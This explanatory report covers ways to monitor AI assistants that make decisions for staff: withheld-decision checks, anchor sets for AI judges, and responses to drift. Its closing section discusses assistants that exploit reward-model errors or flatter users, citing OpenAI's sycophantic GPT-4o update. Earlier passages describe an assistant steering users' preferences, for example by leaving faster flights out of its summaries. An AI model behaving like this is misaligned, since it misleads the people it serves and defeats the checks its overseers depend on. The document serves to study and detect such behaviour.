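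In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and asked them before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The change depended on the assigned topic. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters and by 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics. This difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversations caused the change. These are stated preferences, though, and the researchers did not track whom people later turned to.

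The most useful study for designing a check is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 4,965 X users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect, partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is gone. An assistant could have a similar lasting effect by enrolling an employee in a hotel chain's loyalty scheme, which would give the employee a good reason, created entirely by the assistant, to choose that chain even when deciding unaided.

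### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) is about what an AI should aim for if its actions can change what people want. The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can then change the state of mind as well as the situation, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The same person can therefore score the same action differently in different states of mind, and the model does not determine which score the AI should use.

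In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each exposure will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, and Bob would approve if asked at the end.

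Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for the AI to be aligned with such a person.

| Definition | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
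| Natural shifts | Those of the person they would have become without the AI | Rules out improvements that need the AI's help, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
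| Privileged reward | Those of one version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every version the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

Using people's initial preferences is not a safe way to remove an AI's reasons to influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

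Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples prove that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. The result is stronger because they assume the AI knows everyone's possible preferences, so better data on what people want would not remove the conflict. But people need no such theory to help friends whose wishes change, and Carroll and colleagues hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable compromises.

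The disagreement rate corresponds to the first definition, because it compares each committed choice with what the person wants at the time. Measuring this rate gives the assistant no reason to influence anyone. But if the organisation trained the assistant to keep disagreement low over a whole year, the assistant could succeed by changing the staff's tastes. Hiding the assistant's choice wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant makes the other 95% of decisions and can use them to influence the next withheld one. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, by contrast, can't gain by influencing the answer it is scored on.

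### Which changes are legitimate

An employee who used to fly to a regional office might choose the train unaided after an assistant has booked it for a year. They may have discovered that they can work on board, they may wrongly believe the train is quicker because the assistant left the faster flights out of its summaries, or they may just have got used to it. The log would look the same in all three cases. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their formal examples, where a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

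Most people would accept the first change and reject the second. The best argument for treating them differently is that the first rests on a true discovery and would persist after a full account of its history, while the second would disappear once the employee saw a timetable. Changes made by habit are harder to judge. People acquire many tastes through repetition, such as a love of the food they grew up with, and we still regard those tastes as their own. But here the assistant chooses what to repeat, and a seller may have influenced that choice.

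Real cases can be hard to sort into these categories. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of people who had spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Even people who had wanted a human became more likely to choose AI after trying it, and they rated its support more highly than they had expected. That looks like learning about an unfamiliar option. In the month-long study, however, people whose AI more often validated their feelings or expressed affection were more likely to prefer it afterwards, which could reflect either good support or flattery.

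Another approach is to decide which version of the person has authority. The case for the earlier self is that it agreed to the delegation, and its preferences are the only ones the assistant certainly did not shape. If later approval were enough, a manipulator could justify anything by changing the person until they approved of it. People also sometimes bind their later selves on purpose, as Alice does in Carroll and colleagues' example when she asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. But the earlier self may have known less, and it would be absurd to hold the new parent to last year's taste for cheap flights.

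The later self is the one who takes the train or sleeps in the hotel, and usually has experience that the earlier self lacked. Overruling a competent adult's current preferences in favour of their earlier ones is paternalistic, and would make it impossible to learn from an assistant. This argument is strong for the train passenger who works on board, but weak for Bob, because his approval is a product of the assistant's influence.

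A third position gives authority to what the person would want if they had the facts, time to think and an understanding of how their preference arose, rather than to what they wanted at either date. This explains why one train passenger's change is acceptable and the other's isn't, and it allows for growth without accepting whatever preference comes last. Its weakness is that nobody can observe what the person would want under those conditions. Someone has to decide which facts and how much thought are enough, and two reasonable procedures could give different answers. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute both whose welfare should count when a person changes and which changes of value are legitimate.

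An employee's current preference about hotels and trains seems a reasonable standard if they know the main facts and have recently tried the alternatives. Their earlier preference deserves more weight when they deliberately set a limit, or when someone else profits from the change.

### Records from before delegation

Before the assistant starts work, the organisation can ask each of its 50 employees to make 20 two-option choices, and record the assistant's choice in each of the 1,000 cases. A year later, staff answer the same cases again. The cases and the assistant's recorded choices are fixed, so if the rate at which staff disagree with the assistant changes by more than chance would explain, the staff must have changed. A fall from 14% to 11% would mean 30 fewer disagreements, about twice the typical chance variation.

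This record can show that people have moved towards the assistant, which the ordinary disagreement rate cannot, but it can't show why. Staff may have read the same reviews as the assistant, or may be making fewer slips than before. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seemed to change how they decided within days, without any AI. With only 20 cases per employee, the record also gives little information about any one of them.

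At two minutes a choice, each round takes the organisation about 33 hours. In the second round the cases are hypothetical, and they become outdated as hotels close and prices rise. The organisation can't postpone the first round, because a record made after six months of delegation already reflects six months of the AI's influence.

### People who delegate less or later

A comparison group can show whether delegation caused the change. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI. A randomly chosen group that starts delegating later provides an estimate of that development. If both groups come to prefer trains, the cause is probably something they share, such as worse airport queues. If only the delegating group does, the assistant is the likely cause, though the comparison doesn't show whether it taught people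 something or misled them.

The results from X show why the group should start late instead of stopping early. About three-quarters of the users were already on the algorithmic feed. A study that only switched the algorithm off would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that the algorithm had no influence. The pause itself can also change people, so those who stop using an assistant don't simply return to what they would have been without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who had given up AI for a time were still using it less and feeling less lonely two weeks after the trial ended. Some differences in their sense of competence and autonomy appeared only then.

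The two groups need to differ a lot in how much they delegate. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in disagreement from 14% to 11%, the organisation needs about 1,900 unaided decisions from each group. If it compared withholding rates of 5% and 20% instead, as it might to measure loss of skill, both groups would still delegate most decisions. Assuming that influence is proportional to the share delegated, the difference in disagreement would shrink to about half a percentage point, and the organisation would need about 70,000 unaided decisions from each group.

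Delaying delegation for one category of decision takes less work than delaying it for all of them. Ten employees could book their own hotels for six months while the assistant recorded what it would have chosen. At two bookings a day each and ten minutes a booking, this would take about 400 hours of extra work. That would yield enough decisions, but from so few people that two or three unusual travellers could distort the result. The other 40 employees would also produce only about 500 withheld hotel bookings, so the organisation would have to withhold more of theirs. If the delegating staff praise the chain to their colleagues, the comparison group may pick up their tastes, which would hide part of the assistant's influence.

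### Asking people whether they endorse the change

The organisation can show an employee their old and new choices and ask which they stand by, and why. This takes only a few minutes and can reveal a false belief, such as the idea that the train is faster. It also respects the employee's right to change their mind.

But the influence may also have produced the endorsement, as it would in Bob's case, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The organisation can make the question more informative by showing the employee how often the assistant booked the chain and which hotels it passed over. It can also ask in advance which changes the employee would welcome. Someone might be happy to discover that they like trains but object to being steered towards one hotel chain. The assistant has not yet had a chance to shape that answer, so the organisation can judge later changes against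 it, though few people can foresee every change that will matter to them.

Watching the employee's choices for longer may not settle the question. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an idealised user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. They prove that some users who misperceive results behave exactly like accurate users in a different world. Suppose half of all stays at a hotel are good, but an employee remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. That employee will act like an accurate observer of a hotel where 70% of stays are good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), so the two cannot be distinguished from their choices, however long the record.

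Biechy and colleagues also prove that making one option fail many times in a row can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict what one already believes. An unbiased user gives up the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on prior beliefs, and an employer can hardly run it when that would mean deliberately booking people into bad hotels.

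A gentler version, which the proof doesn't cover, is to book an employee's former favourite hotel for a few randomly chosen trips, with their consent. If they go back to choosing it, their preference had probably drifted through lack of contact with it. If they still pick the chain, they are choosing after recent stays at both, though they will have spent a few nights in a hotel they no longer prefer.

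## Finding out what changed after an alarm

An alarm shows that staff and the assistant disagree more than they used to, but it doesn't show which of them has changed. If model error triples from 5% to 15%, disagreement rises from 14% to 22%. If the model stays the same and the staff's slip rate doubles from 10% to 20%, disagreement rises by almost the same amount:

d = 0.05 + 0.20 − (2 × 0.05 × 0.20) = 23%

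A CUSUM tuned to 22% would signal after about 297 withheld decisions in the first case and 240 in the second. Collecting more withheld decisions hardly helps. At a threshold of 1,000, even someone who knew that the new rate was either 22% or 23% would need about 24,000 of them, nearly a working year's worth, to tell which it was.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm. Retraining a sound model on careless answers may make it worse, and blaming the staff when the model is failing leaves it making 95% of decisions. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in machine learning generally, where a software fault needs a different response from a change in users' behaviour. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, adds that poorly explained alerts make people pay less attention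 to later ones.

### Li's anchor method

The supplier of the expensive AI judge in Li's monitoring system can update the judge without notice, so a fall in scores may mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter.

Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed set of old cases with recorded human answers. The organisation sets these cases aside before monitoring starts and never changes the human scores. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again, and the software calculates

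gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.5 means the judge and the people agree. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over the whole set. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, and the current judge gives 0.6 to an answer that people scored at 0.8. The gap is then 0.4.

A second e-process, separate from the one that monitors the product, bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, the software multiplies its value by

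1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. With λ at 1, the example multiplies the value by 1.1. Another e-process with the sign reversed bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each scoring criterion has its own pair, and the anchor alarm goes off when any of them reaches a threshold. With five criteria and an accepted false-alarm risk of 10%, the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100.

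A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. Li therefore waits for a set number of outputs after a product alarm before deciding what changed. If the anchor alarm has gone off by then, Li concludes that the judge changed, and otherwise that the product did. If both changed, the verdict is still that the judge changed, because nobody can trust its scores of the product until someone has checked it against people again.

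The method works because a change in the product can't affect the judge's scores on old cases. So if only the product has changed, the chance of wrongly concluding that the judge changed is at most 10%, however long the window is. A longer window delays the conclusion about the product but allows more time to detect a change in the judge using the anchors.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, using streams of 1,200 outputs in which the change came after the first 300. One test replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every fifth output, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never misclassified the replacement as a change in the product. But this replacement was very unlikely to trigger a product alarm, because the new judge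 was more lenient and the product monitor detected only falls in quality.

In a harder test, the same judge received stricter instructions, which lowered the product's scores. On chatbot answers, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a window of 300. On summaries, where the instructions lowered the scores more, the larger window reduced these errors from 5 to 0. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product.

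Using too few anchors can be worse than using none, because they can make a wrong verdict look better supported. In one test, Li made the judge artificially stricter and left the product unchanged. With 50 anchors, one of which was re-scored after every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. With 200 anchors and re-scoring after every five outputs, it made no such errors.

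Li also applied a rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry's default method, to the same anchor scores. This test compares the recent gap with the baseline after every new score, at the usual 5% level. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. A Page-Hinkley test with a carefully chosen threshold raised false alarms on 8% of those streams but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs.

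### When the person may have changed

Li's method assumes that the recorded human answers remain correct. If people's standards change, a larger gap no longer shows that the judge has changed, so Li recommends refreshing the answers from time to time. When the answers record preferences, the organisation also wants to detect changes in the people themselves. The new parent's old answers favour the cheapest flight, so an assistant that has learned their new preference will score worse against those answers than one that hasn't.

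The organisation should therefore compare the model's current choices with its past ones to see whether it has changed. The 1,000 two-option cases that staff answered before delegation can serve as the anchor set, since the log also contains the assistant's choices. The software gives the current assistant each case with the original options, prices and other inputs. If the assistant's answers vary by chance, the organisation needs to know how often they varied before any change to the assistant. Comparing the new choices with the old human answers can then suggest whether an update made the assistant worse, provided that preferences haven't changed.

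If the choices have changed, the organisation can look for the cause by replacing one part at a time. For example, if the new model with the old memory of each employee changes 2% of choices, and the old model with the new memory changes 11%, the memory is the likelier cause. Leest and colleagues propose a general version in which software swaps old and new parts of a causal map of the system and calculates how much each contributes to a shift. Their paper outlines the approach but doesn't test it.

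When employees answer old cases again, a different answer may reflect a changed preference or a slip on one of the two occasions. At the usual slip rate of 10%, 18% of answers differ even if preferences stay the same. This rises to 26% if the slip rate has since doubled to 20% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and to 25% if preferences have instead reversed in one case out of nine. To tell these explanations apart, the organisation needs to give the same person the same case twice within the new period. A lasting change in preferences affects both answers equally, so differences between them reflect slips.

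The US national school assessment makes two similar comparisons. According to NCES, the government agency that runs it, a second scorer marks a random sample of the current year's answers, about 1,000 out of 20,000 in large assessments. Current scorers also re-mark answers from an earlier assessment, and the agency compares their scores with the old ones. For questions with two or three possible scores, NCES says agreement across years should be within 8% of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year. The agency therefore judges change against the ordinary inconsistency between scorers. However, it can treat the scoring guide as fixed, while an employee's taste in hotels may legitimately change from year to year.

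### A diagnostic table

The table shows the results the four comparisons would give in the running example. Each percentage is the share of cases in which the two choices differ. The percentages are based on the assumptions that each case has two options, the assistant always gives the same answer to the same inputs, and preference changes affect old and new cases equally.

| What changed | New withheld cases, person and assistant | Same case put twice to a person in one period | Old cases put again to the person | Old cases put again to the model | What else could explain the pattern |
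|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 18% | 18% | 0% | A shared error that misleads both sides |
| Model: error rises to 15% | 22% | 18% | 18% | At least 10% | A change in the assistant's memory of its users |
| Preferences: reversed in one case in nine | 22% | 18% | 25% | 0% | New knowledge, or influence from the assistant |
| Consistency: slip rate rises to 20% | 23% | 32% | 26% | 0% | **Ambiguous:** preferences may also have changed or become unsettled |
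| Mix: unfamiliar cases rise from 10% to 40% | 20% | 25% | 17% | 0% | **Ambiguous** until results are separated by type of case |
| New listings that mislead the model | 22% | 18% | 18% | 0% | **Ambiguous:** faulty data or new facts could look the same |

The row for the mix of cases uses the earlier slip rates for familiar and unfamiliar decisions. In this row, people contradict themselves more often only because more of their cases are unfamiliar, so separating the results by familiarity removes the ambiguity about what changed.

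*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) turns this idea into a general method. It compares performance before and after a change on the kinds of cases that appear in both periods. A decline on these shared cases suggests that the right answers have changed, and the method attributes the rest of the decline to changes in the mix of cases. Here, the change in mix explains the whole rise in disagreement. But if the organisation had never handled a foreign booking before, it would have no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

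The last row is the hardest to interpret. Old cases contain the old listings, so replaying them can't show that a seller has since misled the assistant. A broken price feed would produce the same pattern, because the replay uses stored prices, and so would reviews that only the assistant has read. The organisation can check its data feeds and show employees some of the new disagreements, along with all the facts that either side had. Leest and colleagues propose a procedure that can end in "cannot determine", and an organisation should allow for that result too.

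Several things may also have changed at once. Suppose repeated cases show that the slip rate is now 20%, and disagreement on withheld cases is 29%. The formula for model error gives (0.29 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 15%, so both the staff and the model have become less reliable. This calculation can reveal both problems, unlike Li's rule, which gives a single verdict, but only if the organisation measures the slip rate accurately.

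### What the comparisons cost

Replaying old cases to the model takes no staff time, so it makes sense to do that first. The organisation can also separate its existing withheld decisions by type with little effort. The other two comparisons need new human answers.

As the table shows, people change their answers in 18% of same-period repeats at a slip rate of 10% and in 32% at 20%. An e-process that bets on 32% against 18% grows on a logarithmic scale by an average of

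0.32 × ln(0.32 / 0.18) + 0.68 × ln(0.68 / 0.82) = 0.057

for each pair. Reaching a threshold of 1,000 takes 6.91 / 0.057, or about 120 pairs. If the first answer in each pair comes from an ordinary withheld decision, staff have to make only 120 extra choices. At two minutes each, that is four hours for the whole organisation, or about five minutes per employee.

A threshold of 1,000 may be stricter than necessary for a single investigation. A threshold of 20 keeps the chance of wrongly concluding that consistency has fallen to at most 5%, and requires only about 53 pairs. Small changes require many more pairs. At a threshold of 1,000, the organisation would need about 2,200 pairs to detect a rise in the slip rate from 10% to 12%.

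Even 120 pairs don't give a precise estimate of model error. If people change 32% of their answers, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for the estimated slip rate and at least 5 points for the resulting estimate of model error. The organisation would know that its staff had become less consistent but might not know whether model error was 5% or 10%.

Asking staff to decide old cases again takes longer. Telling 25% from 18% requires about 440 answers at a threshold of 1,000, or 15 hours of staff time. Fewer answers may be enough to detect a large change in one person. If the new parent's model error has risen to 37.5%, they would probably change about 8 of their 20 old answers, compared with 3 or 4 from slips alone. Slips alone would produce eight or more changes less than 2% of the time. Asking the employee whether anything has changed would take even less time.

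### Designing the repeats

The time between the two answers affects whether they match. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which 30 people chose between snacks, with some pairs appearing twice in the same session. People were more likely to repeat a choice if the two appearances were close together. Using a model, the researchers estimated that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents and lowered the value of the other by the same amount, on a scale from $0 to $3. Some apparent slips may therefore be short-lived changes in what a person wants.

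People may also remember their first answer. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed radiology experiments, many of which showed readers the same images more than once, with a median gap of 14 days. Earlier research found that readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and had no conscious memory of them after 50 days. A hotel where someone has stayed is probably easier to remember than an X-ray. An organisation could use hypothetical choices for both answers, though this doubles the number of extra choices.

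Two weeks seems a reasonable gap between a person's two answers to the same question, but it delays the diagnosis, because both answers have to come after the suspected change. A two-day gap would be quicker but would probably make people look more consistent than they are. That matters less if the organisation used the same gap for its baseline. It therefore needs to collect repeats before any alarm. Ten each working day would provide 500 in ten weeks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that commonly used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person, so many existing datasets can't supply this baseline.

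Repeated cases should come from a random sample of all withheld decisions. Suppose the organisation repeats only the 14 cases out of 100 in which the employee and the assistant disagreed. On average, 9.5 of these were slips by staff, most of which they will correct the second time. About 9 of the 14 new answers will match the assistant's choice, so staff will seem to have moved towards the assistant even though their preferences haven't changed.

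Psychologists have found a similar problem in studies of whether choosing something makes people like it more. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* describes a control experiment by Chen and Risen in which participants rated items twice before choosing between them. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still moved apart between the two ratings, although the choice couldn't have caused this.

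### Whether to suspend delegation

While it investigates, the organisation has to decide what the assistant may do. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that uses the correct answers for a small random sample of cases to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If this limit is acceptable, the system makes only minor corrections. Otherwise, it hands decisions to people and then retrains the model or restores an earlier version, with a minimum interval between major interventions. In tests on two image datasets and one synthetic stream, the system almost never kept operating at an unsafe error rate without handing decisions over.

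Proof of safety can take days to obtain, though. Suppose the organisation tolerates a disagreement rate of 16% and the true rate is 14%. An ordinary 95% upper limit typically falls below 16% only after about 800 withheld decisions, or eight working days. A limit that remains valid under constant checking needs more decisions. If the assistant had to stop until the limit fell below 16%, staff would take over 2,000 decisions a day from a model that was working well.

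A rough comparison can help decide whether to suspend delegation during the investigation. Suppose an error, whoever makes it, is as bad as the effort of making five decisions. A delegated decision then has an average burden of 5e, where e is the model's error rate. An unaided decision has an average burden of 1 + 5s, where s is the person's slip rate, which comes to 1.5 if they slip 10% of the time. Suspending delegation therefore reduces the burden only when model error exceeds 30%. At 15%, the assistant can keep working during the investigation. The new parent should take back their decisions, because model error for those is 37.5%. For decisions where an error is as bad as the effort of making 20 decisions, the limit falls to 15%.

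If replaying old cases shows that an update caused the problem, the organisation can restore the previous version if the supplier allows it. Until then, it can stop delegating decisions in the categories where the new version does badly.

### Moving a threshold or retraining the model

Many systems act alone only when their confidence is above a threshold and pass other cases to people. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of errors the model makes unsupervised, but it doesn't repair the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compared raising the threshold with retraining. A model called Laya sorted user requests into one of five categories and had to be right in at least 95% of the cases it decided alone. People reviewed every case it passed on and a random 5% of those it kept.

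Brom introduced two harmful changes, each in 60 streams of 9,000 requests. One added topics the model had never seen, and the other swapped the meanings of some labels. Brom assigned a penalty of 10 units to each wrong automatic action, 1 to each human review, and none to retraining. Brom checked the model's accuracy in each block of 500 requests after the change.

| Response | Cost per request, new topics | Cost per request, swapped labels | Blocks below 95%, new topics | Blocks below 95%, swapped labels |
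|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold for each block | 0.668 | 0.773 | 37% | 21% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 0.806 | 83% | 62% |
| Retrain when reviews indicate a problem | 0.764 | 0.825 | 86% | 93% |
| Do nothing | 0.920 | 0.883 | 94% | 96% |

Resetting the threshold did best on both measures, even though retraining was free. But it needed far more human work, with 302 reviews per 1,000 requests after the new topics appeared and 572 after the labels changed. At those rates, the organisation's staff would have to handle about 600 or 1,140 of its 2,000 daily decisions. Switching the requests to another language, as Brom also did, hardly affected the model's accuracy. In that case, retraining only when reviews indicated a problem cost about the same as resetting the threshold and needed fewer reviews.

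These results favour resetting the threshold as a first response, but they don't show that retraining is useless. Brom had planned to test whether retraining triggered by reviews would beat the best alternative, and the comparison with resetting the threshold was exploratory. Resetting had also ranked last in preliminary tests on shorter streams. Retraining on reviews started late, typically 1,924 requests after the new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels changed. Even the best response in the table left more than a third of blocks below 95% after the new topics appeared, and Brom concludes that people should then decide what to do with the model.

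A threshold helps most when the model is less confident about the cases it gets wrong. It would suit the foreign office, where staff could take over unfamiliar decisions until the model improves. It would work poorly for the new parent, because the assistant is as confident as ever about the cheap flight. The new parent's case calls for retraining on recent choices, once the organisation has decided that the assistant should follow the new preference.

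Retraining needs enough answers from after the change. Brom's system retrained on the latest 4,000 labelled requests, which the organisation would need 40 working days to collect at 100 a day. A retraining set that mixes old and new answers may teach the model a compromise that nobody wants. In a follow-up test with the new topics, Brom's retraining method improved when it did not retrain on the cases used to reset the threshold. An organisation should likewise set aside some recent answers to check the retrained model.

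### Retraining people

If staff have become less consistent, the organisation should leave the model alone and find out why. NCES's *t statistics* describes a procedure for this in the US school assessment. Scorers mark old answers again, and the software divides the average change in score by its standard error. If the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5, scoring stops until the trainer and supervisor agree on a remedy, usually retraining or a discussion of sample answers. The agency accepts that this will stop scorers unnecessarily about 15% of the time when many answers are compared.

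Training can have a lasting effect when there is a shared standard. In *e-Learning for Instruction and to Improve Reproducibility of Scoring Tumor-Stroma Ratio*, pathologists and trainee doctors took an online course in scoring images of colon tumours. Median agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, rose from 0.72 in the training set to 0.77 in the test and was still 0.76 two months later.

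The office can use similar training for facts and procedures, such as which fares allow changes or how to compare cancellation terms. It should not train employees to reproduce their old choices or the assistant's, since that would lower the disagreement rate whether or not the assistant served them well. If employees know the options but hurry through withheld decisions, setting aside time for those decisions is likely to help more than training.

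## What the check catches when a model is gaming it

Gaming can keep the scores high while people get worse choices, so an organisation may not notice that it needs to repair its model or retrain its staff. The gaming may result from how developers train the assistant, from the assistant having learned to please its users, or from a seller who wants the organisation's business. Withheld decisions expose some of this gaming because the employee makes them without seeing anything the assistant has written.

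### Training that exploits a reward model's errors

A developer who trains an assistant to earn high scores from a reward model also trains it to find the options that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. Then they generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers first rose and then fell, following

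gold score = d × (α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the originals, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers, and falls to 0.66 when it picks the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

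Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. They prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the limit on how far optimisation may move the answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling. Only more comparisons can, and they do so slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The predicted curve fitted their experiments closely, although a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of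 human judges.

Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model can overrate every option by the same amount and still rank them correctly. The harmful errors favour particular options, and those options may be too rare for an ordinary test to find. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the worst of three answers appears 2% of the time but earns the highest reward.

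Suppose, similarly, that one hotel listing in 50 contains a phrase the preference model overrates so much that the listing always wins. Only about 4% of random hotel pairs in a test would include such a listing, so the model would look accurate. But an assistant that searches 60 listings would find at least one such listing in 70% of its searches, and book it. Withheld decisions would expose this because the committed choice comes from the full search. Staff would disagree with nearly three-quarters of the assistant's hotel choices, and a separate detector for hotels would signal within about three working days.

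The check would be less useful against a fault of style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Users and employees noticed the problem by reading the answers. In the running example, the check counts two replies to an invitation as agreeing if they give the same answer and propose the same date, even if one of them mentions goblins.

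The organisation can use withheld decisions to correct a reward model as well as to test it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

### Winning approval without serving the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with users. The model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

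According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not isolate how much each change contributed.

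The evidence before launch was mixed. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test cases, generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. By the Sunday after the release, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

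A model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass the A/B test, because the test's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that OpenAI had just added as a reward. The offline evaluations did not depend on pleasing users, but OpenAI concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Only the expert testers had said that something was off. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let such concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

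Withheld decisions would expose approval-seeking in some tasks and miss it in others. Suppose the assistant has learned that staff like warm, obliging replies, so it accepts nearly every invitation. Staff may approve these replies when they see them but decline a third of the invitations when they decide unaided, and the disagreement rate would show the difference. But if an employee thinks their own plan is good and asks the assistant to assess it, sycophancy makes the assistant more likely to agree with the employee's unaided answer. Much of what went wrong with GPT-4o was advice of this kind. To expose the problem, the organisation would have to ask someone who doesn't know the employee's opinion to assess the plan.

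Studies from 2022 and 2023 had already found that language models often agree with users' opinions and may abandon correct answers when challenged, as Naveed and Fain (2026) recount in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. People can also rate agreeable answers above truthful ones, so training on their ratings can teach a model to mislead them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as better and put more trust in the model that gave them.

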